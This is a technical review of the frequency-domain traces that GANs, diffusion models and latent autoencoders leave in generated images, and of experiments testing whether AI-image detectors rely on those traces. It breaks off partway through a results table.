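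The two studies disagree about how strong the pattern is in Stable Diffusion, perhaps partly because they average differently. Suppose a fixed pattern has a tenth of the amplitude of the random content at the same frequency. Averaging 1,000 residuals shrinks the random content by a factor of about 32, so the pattern becomes about three times as strong as the random content. Averaging 1,000 separate spectra doesn't shrink the random content, so the pattern raises the average by 1 percent or less. *DeepfakeBench* (2023), which compared average spectra over 2,000 images, also found a noticeable checkerboard in GAN images and fewer artifacts in diffusion images.

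The choice of filter also affects the results. Corvi and colleagues averaged separate spectra in their 2023 study and still found clear peaks, but their neural denoiser probably removed more of the visible content than the simpler median filter Ricker and colleagues used.

A generator with weak peaks can still have a periodic pattern. The 2023 study also computed the autocorrelation, which measures how well a residual matches a shifted copy of itself:

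$$R(\Delta m, \Delta n) = \langle x(m,n)\,x(m+\Delta m,\, n+\Delta n)\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all pixels. The autocorrelation holds the same information as the power spectrum but arranges it differently. A pattern with a period of eight pixels spreads its energy over several multiples of 1/8 in the spectrum, but in the autocorrelation these all contribute at a shift of eight pixels. Corvi and colleagues usually found regular patterns in the autocorrelation even for generators that had largely suppressed the spectral peaks, and concluded in 2023 that no generator was free of artifacts.

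JPEG compression can also produce such a pattern, because it processes an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels and leaves a grid with a period of eight. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in images from ADM and Latent Diffusion when the models had trained on bedroom photographs compressed at JPEG quality 75. It was absent when the same models had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which the grid is barely visible. Peaks at multiples of 1/8 are therefore weak evidence of a decoder that upsamples eightfold, unless the training images are known to lack those peaks.

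### Missing detail in pixel-space diffusion

In Ricker and colleagues' comparison, images from the pixel-space models had too little high-frequency energy but no visible grid. To find when this shortfall arose, the researchers followed ADM through its 1,000 denoising steps and compared the spectrum at each step with the spectrum of real photographs. The match was best about ten steps before the end, when the images still contained visible noise. In the last steps, the high-frequency energy fell below the level in photographs, so the network was removing too much high-frequency content along with the noise.

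They attributed this to the training objective, which adds up the squared errors of the noise estimate over all noise levels:

$$L = \sum_t w(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the true noise, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the estimate and $w(t)$ is the weight of step $t$. The last steps produce the finest detail and are the hardest to learn. The weights derived from probability theory emphasise these steps, but they make training difficult, so DDPM gives every step the same weight. IDDPM and ADM add a small share of the objective that uses the theoretical weights, and their spectra are closer to those of real photographs. This supports the explanation, though the three models also differ in other ways.

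Generating images in more steps also reduced the shortfall. But ADM trained on ImageNet had too much high-frequency energy rather than too little. Ricker and colleagues suggested that this might be because it used 250 steps instead of 1,000, but judging by their own test, fewer steps should make the shortfall worse.

The shortfall was also hard to detect in a single image. A linear classifier, given a 64×64-pixel crop and the best of several transforms, averaged 90.9 percent accuracy on the five GANs and 63.1 percent on the five diffusion models. It reached 73.0 percent on Latent Diffusion but only 54.7 percent on ADM.

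### How an autoencoder loses sensor noise

A photograph contains random noise from the camera's sensor, and an autoencoder tends to remove it. Suppose three photographs of the same wall have brightness values of 98, 100 and 102 at one pixel because of noise, and the encoder gives all three the same code. The decoder must then output a single value for all of them. The average squared error is 2.67 if it outputs 100 and 6.67 if it outputs 102. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will therefore output the average of the images that share a code, which removes any noise the code doesn't record.

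Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, state this as a proposition about spectra. They treat an image as $x = s + n$, where $s$ is the meaningful content and $n$ is the noise. If $z$ is the code, the best reconstruction is the average $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$, and the variance of the images splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)].$$

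The reconstruction keeps only the first part. The same split applies to each frequency, so the reconstruction can't have more power than the original at any of them. To show that the loss falls mainly on high frequencies, Nebioglu and colleagues assume that the code is nearly independent of the noise and that noise dominates the high frequencies.

The first assumption is plausible because the code is much smaller than the image. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values, while a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. A second theorem assumes that the code can hold only a limited amount of information. Under that assumption, the share of energy retained falls about fourfold with each finer level of detail, because each level has four times as many coefficients to describe.

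Modern autoencoders are trained to minimise squared error, to match the original image's features in an image classifier, and to succeed against a discriminator. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that sensor noise has little effect on the classifier features, so matching them doesn't train the decoder to preserve the noise. However, a discriminator can reward the decoder for adding plausible fine detail that wasn't in the original. The second theorem includes a separate term for energy that the decoder adds, so a real decoder could lose the original noise without its output having less high-frequency energy overall.

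The experiments give more direct evidence that the original noise is lost than that energy drops in general. Nebioglu and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a model replaces one part of a photograph. The decoder redraws the whole picture, including the background outside the replaced part. In the background, inpainting destroyed the match with the camera's noise fingerprint, a fixed pattern of small differences in sensitivity between the sensor's pixels. Encoding and decoding the photograph without any diffusion reproduced 97.3 percent of the measured change in the background's spectrum, so in this setting the change is almost entirely a decoder trace.

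### Spectral tail uplift

A decoder that only averaged away noise would not explain the upturn at the very end of many generated spectra. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, call this upturn spectral tail uplift. They found that generated images may have too much or too little energy in the high-frequency band as a whole, while the end of the curve bends upward in both cases. The radial power spectrum $S(\rho)$ shows uplift if it falls to a minimum beyond some starting frequency $\rho_0$ and then rises until the highest frequency, $\rho = 1$. The size of the rise is

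$$\Delta = \log_{10} S(1) - \min_{\rho \ge \rho_0} \log_{10} S(\rho).$$

$\Delta$ is zero for a curve that falls all the way. A value of 0.12 means the power at the end of the curve is 32 percent above its minimum.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, along with pink noise, a random signal whose power falls steadily with frequency. They then changed one part of the network at a time. In one version they removed the activations, the nonlinear functions between the filters. In another they kept the activations but replaced the trained weights with random ones.

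| Version of the autoencoder | $\Delta$ for pink noise | $\Delta$ for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Activations removed | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random weights | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The pink noise had no uplift before it entered the network, so the network must have produced the uplift. Tests on eight other autoencoders gave consistent results. Li and colleagues also note that uplift occurs in generators whose last upsampling stage doesn't insert zeros, so zero insertion at that stage can't be the general cause.

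Their explanation starts from the fact that nonlinear functions, unlike filters, can create new frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

$$\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta.$$

Squaring a wave of 1/8 cycle per pixel thus produces one of 1/4, and squaring that produces one of 1/2. More generally, if the highest frequency in a signal is $M$ and the activation is a polynomial of degree $d$, the highest frequency in the output is $dM$. After $L$ layers, a wave of frequency $k_0$ can produce one of frequency $d^L k_0$ if no filter along the way blocks it. Li and colleagues call the new waves harmonics and argue that training shapes the filters so that harmonics build up at the end of the spectrum.

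The mathematics shows that new frequencies can arise, but not that they collect at the high end of the spectrum. The theorems describe a continuous signal, whereas on a pixel grid some harmonics land at lower frequencies. For example, doubling a frequency of 3/8 cycle per pixel gives 3/4, which is the same as 1/4 on the grid. The highest harmonic can also be extremely weak. With five squaring layers, filters that leave every frequency unchanged and an input of amplitude 1, the formula gives that harmonic a power of about $5 \times 10^{-20}$. Li and colleagues present the model only as an explanation of the mechanism, and say that the filters may suppress or preserve the harmonics.

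The experiments are stronger evidence, but every version kept the upsampling layers, so the activations may have been acting on a pattern that upsampling had already created. ReLU, for example, can turn differences between even and odd pixels into an alternation that raises the high-frequency end of the spectrum. Removing the activations from a trained network without retraining it also changes the signal that every later filter receives. A test that changed the upsampling layers and kept the activations would help separate the effects of upsampling from those of the activations.

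Li and colleagues expect uplift in nearly all generators, because nearly all have trained weights and nonlinear activations. They measured it in BigGAN (a GAN), Midjourney, latent diffusion, the autoregressive generator Infinity and images reconstructed by several autoencoders. The pixel-space models in Ricker and colleagues' comparison also have trained weights and nonlinear activations, but their spectra showed no uplift, so these properties are not sufficient to produce it. The difference may arise because the U-Net in these models outputs an estimate of the noise, while a decoder outputs the image itself.

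Uplift also shows that the proposition about lost noise, under which a reconstruction never has more high-frequency power than the original, can't hold exactly for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Li and colleagues found that this autoencoder added high-frequency energy to the images it reconstructed. Both findings make sense if the decoder loses the camera's noise and adds a different signal near the high-frequency end of the spectrum.

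Li and colleagues then used uplift to train a detector. During training, an auxiliary network takes the radial spectrum as input, and one part of the network receives only the range from 0.7 to 1. The detector receives ordinary pixels, and a penalty pushes its internal features towards those of the auxiliary network. After training, the detector runs without the auxiliary network.

The method reached an average balanced accuracy of 97.0 percent on nine benchmarks. Li and colleagues report 94.2 percent for the same detector without the auxiliary network, although the nine scores they list for it average 94.8. Most of the gain came from the end of the spectrum. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points when the tail part received only the range from 0.9 to 1, and by 0.3 points when it received the range from 0.6 to 0.9.

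About half of the total improvement came from ForenSynths, a benchmark of GAN images, where accuracy rose from 83.8 to 94.7 percent. On images from FLUX, a recent latent diffusion model, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 95.7 percent. The cue is evidently useful, but these results don't show that it helps most with the newest generators.

### Have newer generators suppressed the traces?

Papers from 2026 still disagree on whether diffusion models leave such traces. Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *S2F-Net*, write that newer models have effectively suppressed the fixed patterns of early GANs through better upsampling and noise modelling. As evidence, they show average cosine spectra in which diffusion images lack the clusters of high-frequency energy found in GAN images. But they also write in their introduction that upsampling leaves periodic grids in generated images in general. Uddin, Tasnim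 and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?*, go further, stating that diffusion models don't share the upsampling or spectral characteristics of GANs. This claim, made while reviewing earlier detectors, is too broad, since U-Nets and latent decoders both upsample.

*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) reports the opposite. It used a neural denoiser to remove the visible content and found strong peaks in images from every generator it examined, typically with periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. A period of 16 could come from a decoder that enlarges by 16, or from one that enlarges by 8 if the values on the small grid alternate. Hu and colleagues' average spectra are weaker evidence about faint peaks, because ordinary picture content can hide a periodic pattern in such an average.

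Even if all these generators leave peaks, the peaks differ between generators. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* finds a different arrangement for each one. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) describes vertical stripes in the spectrum of ProGAN, an early GAN, and isolated spots in the spectrum of Stable Diffusion, at mostly separate frequencies. It subtracts one spectrum from the other, finds both patterns in the result, and concludes that such traces add together without interfering. The subtraction supports the claim that the frequencies are mostly separate, but it doesn't test for interference, because both patterns would appear in the result whether or not they could coexist in one image.

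The best evidence on FLUX concerns its autoencoder. Nebioglu and colleagues measured how much the unedited background of an inpainted picture changed. The score was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for its successor SDXL and 1.63 for FLUX.1. RePaint, which works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged, scored 0. FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers at each position of its small grid, while the other two autoencoders store four, so its code can hold more detail. This larger code reduced the decoder trace without removing it. In all three autoencoders, pictures with more fine detail had larger reconstruction errors, with correlations of about 0.94.

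Autoregressive generators that use a decoder leave similar traces. The 2023 study by Corvi and colleagues found similar artifacts in images from Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, which share an architecture. Infinity, a much newer generator, shows spectral tail uplift. These results suggest that how a generator produces its final pixels matters more than whether it creates the small grid by diffusion or by prediction.

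Detection scores are a poor substitute for measured spectra. *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark of modern generators, includes a detector branch that measures the strength and phase of frequencies in 16 rings and four directions. But the branch first shrinks any image whose longer side exceeds 128 pixels. For an image 1,024 pixels wide, the smaller copy can only represent frequencies up to 1/16 cycle per original pixel, so peaks at 1/8 and above can't appear at their original frequencies. A high score from this branch would therefore not show that a generator leaves decoder peaks.

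The evidence is weakest for closed commercial generators. The uplift in Midjourney's images shows that at least one commercial system leaves this trace. But outside researchers can't run Midjourney's final stage separately or replace its activations, so they can't test the cause as Li and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

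## How do we know that detectors use these traces?

An image can contain an upsampling trace that has no effect on a detector's score, so finding the trace in the spectrum does not show that the detector uses it. Some researchers have built classifiers that receive little besides the trace, to test whether it is enough to separate real from generated images. Others have trained classifiers on photographs with simulated traces. The most informative experiments add or remove the trace, change as little else in the image as possible, and record how the detector responds.

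### Classifiers that receive only the spectrum

The linear classifier with which Frank and colleagues separated StyleGAN portraits from photographs did perfectly on the cosine transform and much worse on pixels. Its decision rule is simple enough to write out. It labels an image as generated if

$$b + \sum_k w_k \log|D_k| > 0,$$

where $D_k$ is the image's coefficient for the $k$-th cosine wave, $w_k$ is a learned weight and $b$ is a constant. Frank and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated portraits and tested it on 5,000 more of each.

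The cosine transform alone can't explain the improvement. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so any weighted sum of coefficients is also a weighted sum of pixels. The improvement comes from taking the logarithm of each coefficient's size, which discards its sign. Suppose half of the generated images contain a faint pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, and the other half contain the same pattern with the signs reversed. A weighted sum of pixels that rises for one half falls for the other, so no threshold separates both halves from images without the pattern. The pattern's coefficients have the same size in both halves, so a single weight is enough to detect it.

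The classifier's weights show which frequencies mattered. When Frank and colleagues kept only the most useful frequencies, these formed a grid, even for the StyleGAN version with the longest smoothing filter. This classifier therefore used frequencies at which upsampling leaves copies.

We can't tell from this what a larger network uses when it receives ordinary pixels. Frank and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network to sort bedroom pictures into real images and the output of four GANs. It scored 98.95 percent on pixels and 99.64 percent on the cosine transform. With a fifth of the training images, the scores were 85.82 and 99.14 percent. The task was easier to learn from the spectrum, but with the full training set the pixel network did almost as well, and we can't tell from its score whether it had found the same grid.

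*Beyond Spectral Peaks* tested a simpler detector with no learned weights. It filters out the visible content, averages the strength of the remaining signal at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel, and compares the result with a threshold set to flag 5 percent of a separate set of real images. It caught 98.5 to 100 percent of uncompressed images from DALL·E 3, FLUX 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney, but only 30 to 64 percent from four other generators. (The paper prints an average of 85.9 percent, but the eight scores average 75.8.) Peaks alone are enough to identify images from some recent commercial generators.

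### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Upsampling also affects how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which a detector can measure without a Fourier transform. Take nearest-neighbour upsampling, which turns the values $a, b, c$ into $a, a, b, b, c, c$, and then apply a filter with weights $[p, q, r]$. The two pixels that came from $b$ now differ by

$$p(b-a) + r(c-b),$$

while the second of them differs from the next pixel, which came from $c$, by $q(c-b)$. If the values rise by a steady amount $s$, the steps alternate between $(p+r)s$ and $qs$. They are equal only if $q = p + r$, which is also the condition for a filter to block the copy of the average.

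In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a detector based on this idea. They divide an image into 2×2-pixel blocks and subtract the first pixel of each block from all four. For example, a block with values 0.93, 1.01, 0.89 and 0.91 becomes 0, 0.08, −0.04 and −0.02. A small convolutional network receives these differences, which they call neighbouring pixel relationships, instead of the image.

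They trained the network only on photographs and ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, then tested it on 28 generators. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, it averaged 92.5 percent accuracy on eight generators from the ForenSynths benchmark, 93.2 percent on nine more GANs, and 95.3, 95.2 and 80.1 percent on three collections of diffusion images. The last collection included Midjourney and DALL·E pictures gathered from the chat platform Discord. The network's mean over all 38 test sets was 92.2 percent, compared with 80.6 for the best earlier detector and 56.8 for Frank and colleagues' method. The conference version gives a mean of 98.0 percent for the nine GANs, but the nine individual scores in its table average 88.1.

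These results show that a classifier can do well on very local differences, but they don't isolate upsampling as the cause. Blocks of 3×3 pixels don't line up with a grid that doubles in size, yet classifiers using them scored between 87.1 and 90.5 percent on ForenSynths, depending on which value was subtracted, compared with 87.5 to 92.5 percent for 2×2 blocks. Subtracting neighbours also removes most of the visible content and leaves fine detail, so any defect in fine detail could contribute. The 28 generators also differ in many ways besides their upsampling layers.

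### Training on simulated fakes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn to recognise a generator's fakes without training on any of them. The generator was CycleGAN, a GAN that turns one kind of picture into another, such as a zebra into a horse. They built a simulator, AutoGAN, with the same network structure as CycleGAN, including the upsampling layers, but trained it to return each photograph almost unchanged. In the process, the network adds its traces to the photograph.

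Zhang and colleagues then trained four classifiers on horse images. They trained two on real images and CycleGAN's images, and two on real images and AutoGAN's copies of them. In each pair, one classifier received pixels and the other the logarithm of the spectrum. They tested all four on real and CycleGAN images from 14 categories, including horses, and repeated the experiment with each of the other categories as training data. The last column averages the results over all 14 training categories.

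| Fakes used for training | Input | Accuracy, trained on horses | Average over 14 training categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | pixels | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| CycleGAN | spectrum | 92.9% | 82.6% |
| AutoGAN | pixels | 65.3% | 61.0% |
| AutoGAN | spectrum | 94.0% | 70.7% |

The classifier trained on the spectra of simulated fakes did slightly better than the one trained on real CycleGAN output, although its training data included no CycleGAN images. It must have learned something that the outputs of AutoGAN and CycleGAN have in common. That can't be how CycleGAN draws a horse's legs or gets a zebra's stripes wrong, because AutoGAN's copies contain no such errors.

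Horses were a favourable choice of training images, however. Classifiers trained on simulated spectra averaged above 90 percent only when the training images were horses, summer landscapes or general photographs. Those trained on apples, oranges or building façades averaged between 49 and 58 percent, and those trained on any of the four categories of paintings averaged about 60. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fruit and façade results to heavy compression, which had removed much of the high-frequency content from the original pictures. Nearly every classifier trained on other images did poorly on satellite maps. The horse-trained spectrum classifiers scored 50.0 percent on them with CycleGAN training and 63.5 percent with AutoGAN training. More varied training images helped, and an AutoGAN trained on 4,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, gave an average of 92.3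 percent.

Part of the spectrum's advantage over pixels in the average scores may also come from failed training runs. Three of the pixel classifiers trained on CycleGAN paintings have exactly the same score in every test category, as they would if each gave every image the same label.

AutoGAN copies its target's filters and training method as well as its upsampling layers, so the classifier could have learned a trace of any of these. Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating upsampling by changing the upsampler in CycleGAN. A classifier trained on images from the version with transposed convolution scored 93.1 percent on that version but 54.0 percent on a version with nearest-neighbour upsampling. A classifier trained on the nearest-neighbour version scored 97.5 percent on that version and 89.4 percent on the other. Classifiers trained on the middle or high third of the spectrum, where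 the copies lie, did better than one trained on the low third.

The upsampler comparison is good evidence that a spectrum classifier depends on the kind of upsampling. But giving a classifier spectra already directs it towards upsampling traces, and most detectors in use receive ordinary pixels instead.

### Changing the background and keeping the edit

Inpainting lets researchers test such detectors directly. The decoder of a latent diffusion model redraws the background along with the replaced object, so researchers can remove either the decoder trace in the background or the generated object while keeping the other.

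Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 matched sets of three images from four collections of photographs, using three inpainting models. Each set contains the original photograph, the inpainted image, and an "exchange", which combines the generated region with the original background. All three went through the same JPEG compression, so file format can't explain a difference between them. Half of the generated regions cover less than about 4 percent of the picture.

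A detector that recognised the generated object should flag the second and third images about equally often, because the object is the same in both. The table shows how often six systems flagged each kind of image. The figures for real photographs follow from the accuracy and recall that Nebioglu and colleagues report.

| Detector | Real photographs flagged | Inpainted images flagged | Exchanged images flagged |
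|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 1% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| C2P-CLIP | 27% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| DDA | 3% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 3% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 1% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 1% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

Corvi2023 is a convolutional network from Corvi and colleagues' first study of diffusion images. C2P-CLIP builds on a large model trained to match pictures with captions, so one might expect it to rely more on content. Hive Moderation and Sightengine are commercial services, and Nebioglu and colleagues tested each on 1,000 images. Most of these systems would still perform poorly with a different threshold. AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds, fell from 0.989 to 0.519 for Corvi2023 and from above 0.92 to below 0.59 for the commercial services.

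DDA and B-Free are designed to avoid relying on accidental cues such as subject matter or file format. They are trained on aligned data, in which each fake is a reconstruction of a real image. The autoencoder's trace is therefore what distinguishes the fakes from the real images, which makes DDA's result unsurprising.

B-Free kept much more of its ability to detect generated content. When the generated region covered at most 5 percent of the picture, it flagged 95 percent of the ordinary inpainted images and 51 percent of the exchanged ones. Its balanced accuracy on these exchanged images is still about 74 percent, because it flags only about 3 percent of real photographs. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 51 percent as chance, but it is a detection rate, not an accuracy. When the region covered more than 40 percent of the picture, B-Free flagged 99 percent of the exchanged images.

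Several other detectors' accuracy changed very little, but only because they could already barely detect inpainting. UnivFD, for example, went from 55.2 to 55.0 percent.

### Separating content, background and seam

Unlike an ordinary inpainted image, an exchanged image has the original background and a seam where that background meets the generated region. Nebioglu and colleagues separated these two factors with further variants, including one that keeps the decoder's version of the background but replaces the generated region with real pixels. The table shows how often Corvi2023 labelled each variant as fake.

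| Image | Generated content | Background from autoencoder | Seam | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | no | no | no | 1% |
| Photograph after encoding and decoding | no | yes | no | 91% |
| Real object in inpainted background | no | yes | yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | yes | yes | no | 89% |
| Exchanged image | yes | no | yes | 11% |
| RePaint | yes | no | no | 10% |

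The second row is the most direct evidence. The autoencoder changed real photographs only slightly, without adding or replacing anything in the scene, yet the share labelled fake rose from 1 to 91 percent. In the third and fourth rows, replacing the generated object with the real one changed the rate by only one percentage point. Nebioglu and colleagues treat "real" as the correct answer for every row, which can't be right for the three with generated content, but this doesn't affect the comparison between rows.

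Two of the eight possible combinations are missing: a seam in an otherwise real photograph, and generated content with both an autoencoder background and a seam. RePaint, which works directly on pixels, is also an imperfect comparison. It is a different model, so a detector might miss its generated content for unrelated reasons.

Other detectors also responded to the autoencoder alone. Reconstructing real photographs with it raised the share labelled as fake from about 3 to 94 percent for DDA, from about 27 to 68 percent for C2P-CLIP, and from about 42 to 61 percent for SPAI, a detector that analyses spectra. Nebioglu and colleagues estimate that the background affects Corvi2023, DDA and the commercial services at least 36 times as much as the generated content does. For B-Free and SPAI, they estimate that it has only about twice the effect of the generated content.

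A linear classifier that received only the background's radial power spectrum separated photographs from inpainted images with an AUC of 0.941. Classifiers based on colour and texture reached 0.612 and 0.658. For exchanged images the AUC was necessarily 0.500, because their background is a copy of the photograph's. This result confirms that the images were built correctly but adds no evidence about detectors.

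The autoencoder accounts for about 97 percent of the change in the background's spectrum, measured as a distance between spectra. This figure doesn't measure how often detectors' decisions depend on the autoencoder, and the variants in the table are better evidence on that question.

An independent dataset also supports this. In *TGIF*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) compared edits in which the model redraws the whole picture with edits pasted back into the original. A detector trained on latent diffusion images identified the redrawn pictures with an AUC of 1.00 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.94 for SDXL, although most of each picture still showed the original scene.

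Tools that try to locate an edit had the opposite problem. CAT-Net, for example, scored 0.87 out of 1 at marking the edited pixels in pasted Stable Diffusion 2 edits, but 0.04 when the model had redrawn the whole picture. Redrawing removes the camera noise and compression traces that such tools compare across an image. *TGIF2*, by the same group (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), adds that earlier studies found detectors flagging authentic images after a generative model had processed them without changing what they show.

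### Are the exchanged images merely unusual?

Several of the results are evidence against the idea that detectors fail on exchanged images because the images are unfamiliar. These images combine decoded pixels with camera pixels, and few detectors have trained on anything like them, so a detector might fail on them even if it normally recognises generated content.

Images with a real object in an inpainted background are just as much a mixture of real and generated content, yet Corvi2023 labelled 88 percent of them as fake. A photograph that has only been through the autoencoder isn't a mixture, but it also triggers the detector. A response to the decoder trace explains both results, which an unfamiliar combination can't.

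Nebioglu and colleagues also gave the detectors one part of the image at a time. Corvi2023's accuracy on the generated region alone was 74.7 percent for ordinary inpainting and 75.3 percent for exchanged images, so the exchange hadn't damaged the evidence there. Its accuracy on the background alone fell from 94.9 to 56.1 percent after the exchange. If the researchers had masked the real photographs the same way, accuracy after the exchange should have been exactly 50 percent, because the exchanged images' backgrounds match those of the real photographs. The five systems tested scored between 43 and 62 percent, which suggests some other difference between the inputs also affected the scores.

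The sharp seam between the two parts is not the main reason for the detectors' failure, though it may explain a few percentage points. When Nebioglu and colleagues softened the seam, Corvi2023's accuracy rose from 55.4 to only 59.3 percent and Hive Moderation's from 54.8 to 60.7. Seven ways of joining the two parts all gave accuracies between 53 and 62 percent.

Some widely used editing programs keep the original background, so images that mix it with generated content aren't rare among edited pictures, though they may be rare in the data used to train detectors. Nebioglu and colleagues ran several of these programs without altering the output, and Corvi2023's accuracy on the resulting images was between 56.7 and 58.1 percent.

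These controls make it unlikely that unfamiliarity caused the collapse, but they don't show that the detectors ignore generated content. The generated region has also been through the decoder, so it contains the same trace as an inpainted background, only over a smaller area. A detector that combines evidence from the whole picture might flag an exchanged image less often because the trace covers only 4 percent of the image instead of all of it. That would explain why detection improves with the size of the region, but the improvement could also occur because the detector recognises generated objects more easily when they are large.

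Nebioglu and colleagues next trained four networks to see which evidence they would learn. Networks trained on ordinary inpainting scored 81.9 to 98.4 percent on new images of that kind, but only 55.7 to 60.3 percent on exchanged images. Training on exchanged images raised the scores on such images to 63.0 to 75.3 percent, so the generated region did contain usable evidence, but the decoder trace was evidently easier to learn.

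One result suggests that the networks had learned some of both. The best network trained on ordinary inpainting was 59.8 percent accurate on exchanged images but had an AUC of 0.825. It still gave most exchanged images higher scores than real ones, but without the trace in the background those scores usually stayed below the threshold.

### What people notice

Nebioglu and colleagues also asked 153 people in ten countries to judge 20 images each. The participants correctly identified 71.6 percent of the real photographs as real. They identified 63.8 percent of the ordinary inpainted images as edited and 56.2 percent of the exchanged ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

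Participants labelled 56.2 percent of exchanged images and 28.4 percent of real photographs as edited. The paper describes the first figure as only 6.2 points above chance, but someone guessing "edited" at the second rate would have caught only 28.4 percent of the exchanged images. Participants' balanced accuracy was about 68 percent on ordinary inpainting and 64 percent on exchanged images. Restoring the background made the edits harder to recognise, but people did much better than the commercial services.

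The difference came mostly from faces. On portraits, the share people identified fell from 70.6 to 55.1 percent, while on indoor scenes without faces it barely changed, from 57.9 to 57.3 percent. The decoder slightly distorts faces outside the edited region, and people are good at noticing such distortions. Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors partly rely on the same trace. Both respond to the autoencoder's changes to the background, but a distorted eye is a visible error, and the results for indoor scenes don't show that people use the finer changes in the spectrum.

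### Fully generated images, and peaks as opposed to lost noise

Every image in Nebioglu and colleagues' benchmark began as a photograph, so its original background could be put back. This isn't possible with a fully generated picture, which has no original background and in which the decoder trace and the generated content cover the same pixels. The experiment with reconstructed photographs shows that the trace alone is enough to trigger several detectors, but not whether they would also recognise a fully generated picture without the trace. Nebioglu and colleagues also couldn't test closed commercial editors that redraw the whole picture, because these don't reveal which region they edited.

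The study also treats the decoder's effect as a whole. Its theory concerns the sensor noise that an autoencoder loses, but a decoder also adds spectral peaks, and restoring the original background undoes both changes. In a control that helps to separate them, Nebioglu and colleagues denoised inpainted images and added artificial noise with the statistics of real sensor noise. Corvi2023's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 83.3 percent on these images, compared with 55.4 percent on exchanged images. The absence of realistic noise therefore explains only a small part of its performance. Nebioglu and colleagues suggest that the detector uses a camera's exact noise pattern and the blocks left by JPEG compression, but peaks that survived the denoising would also explain the result.

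*Beyond Spectral Peaks* tested the peaks separately, and on fully generated images. It suppressed the energy at peaks with a period of either 8 or 16 pixels and measured how many images each detector still flagged. The detector that relies only on peaks with a period of 8 flagged 83 percent fewer images, which confirms that the suppression worked. Corvi2023 flagged on average 45 percent fewer after suppressing peaks with a period of 8 and 51 percent fewer with a period of 16. The drop varied widely by generator. It was above 90 percent for FLUX.1 but at most 10 percent for DALL·E 3, Leonardo AI and Starry AI.

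Four other detectors that had worked well on the original images depended much less on peaks. Three of them lost at most 9 percent of their detections on average. The fourth, B-Free, lost 11 percent with a period of 8 and 26 percent with a period of 16. The paper suggests that these detectors were trained on compressed images, in which JPEG's own grid makes peaks an unreliable cue.

They repeated the test on real photographs that had only been through an autoencoder. Removing the peaks reduced Corvi2023's detections by 29 to 41 percent, so it uses the peaks in these photographs but also something else. B-Free flagged 30 to 43 percent more of the photographs after the peaks were removed. Deleting frequencies also removes some of the picture's own content and can leave a new mark, so a change in either direction isn't purely an effect of the missing peaks. On fully generated images, B-Free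 and the three other detectors still kept most of their detections without the peaks, so the peaks can't be their only evidence.

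## Why do detectors fail on generators they were not trained on?

A detector that relies on an upsampling trace can recognise images from a new generator only if that generator leaves a similar trace. In 2019 this restriction seemed mild, because most image generators were convolutional networks that enlarged small grids in much the same way, and a detector trained on one GAN recognised images from many other models. The same detector later missed nearly all images from diffusion models.

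### Training on a single GAN

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 720,000 images. Half were photographs, and half came from 20 ProGAN models, each for a different subject, such as cats, buses or sofas. They tested the detector on ForenSynths, a benchmark they built from the output of 11 models. These were ProGAN; five other GANs; CRN and IMLE, which turn maps of a scene into pictures; SITD, which brightens dark photographs; SAN, which enlarges photographs; and DeepFake, a face-swapping tool.

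They also trained versions with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. In the main version, each image had a 50 percent chance of being blurred and a 50 percent chance of being JPEG-compressed. The test images were not altered. The table shows average precision, for which random scoring gives about 50. The last two columns give results for the spectrum classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, which were trained on CycleGAN's images or AutoGAN's simulated fakes.

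| Test model | ProGAN detector, no augmentation | ProGAN detector, blur and JPEG | CycleGAN spectra | AutoGAN spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100 | 100 | 51.4 | 75.6 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 | 52.7 | 68.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 95.4 | 100 | 100 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 | 70.8 | 61.0 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 98.9 | 64.7 | 80.8 |
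| IMLE | 90.3 | 99.5 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| SITD | 96.2 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 89.9 |
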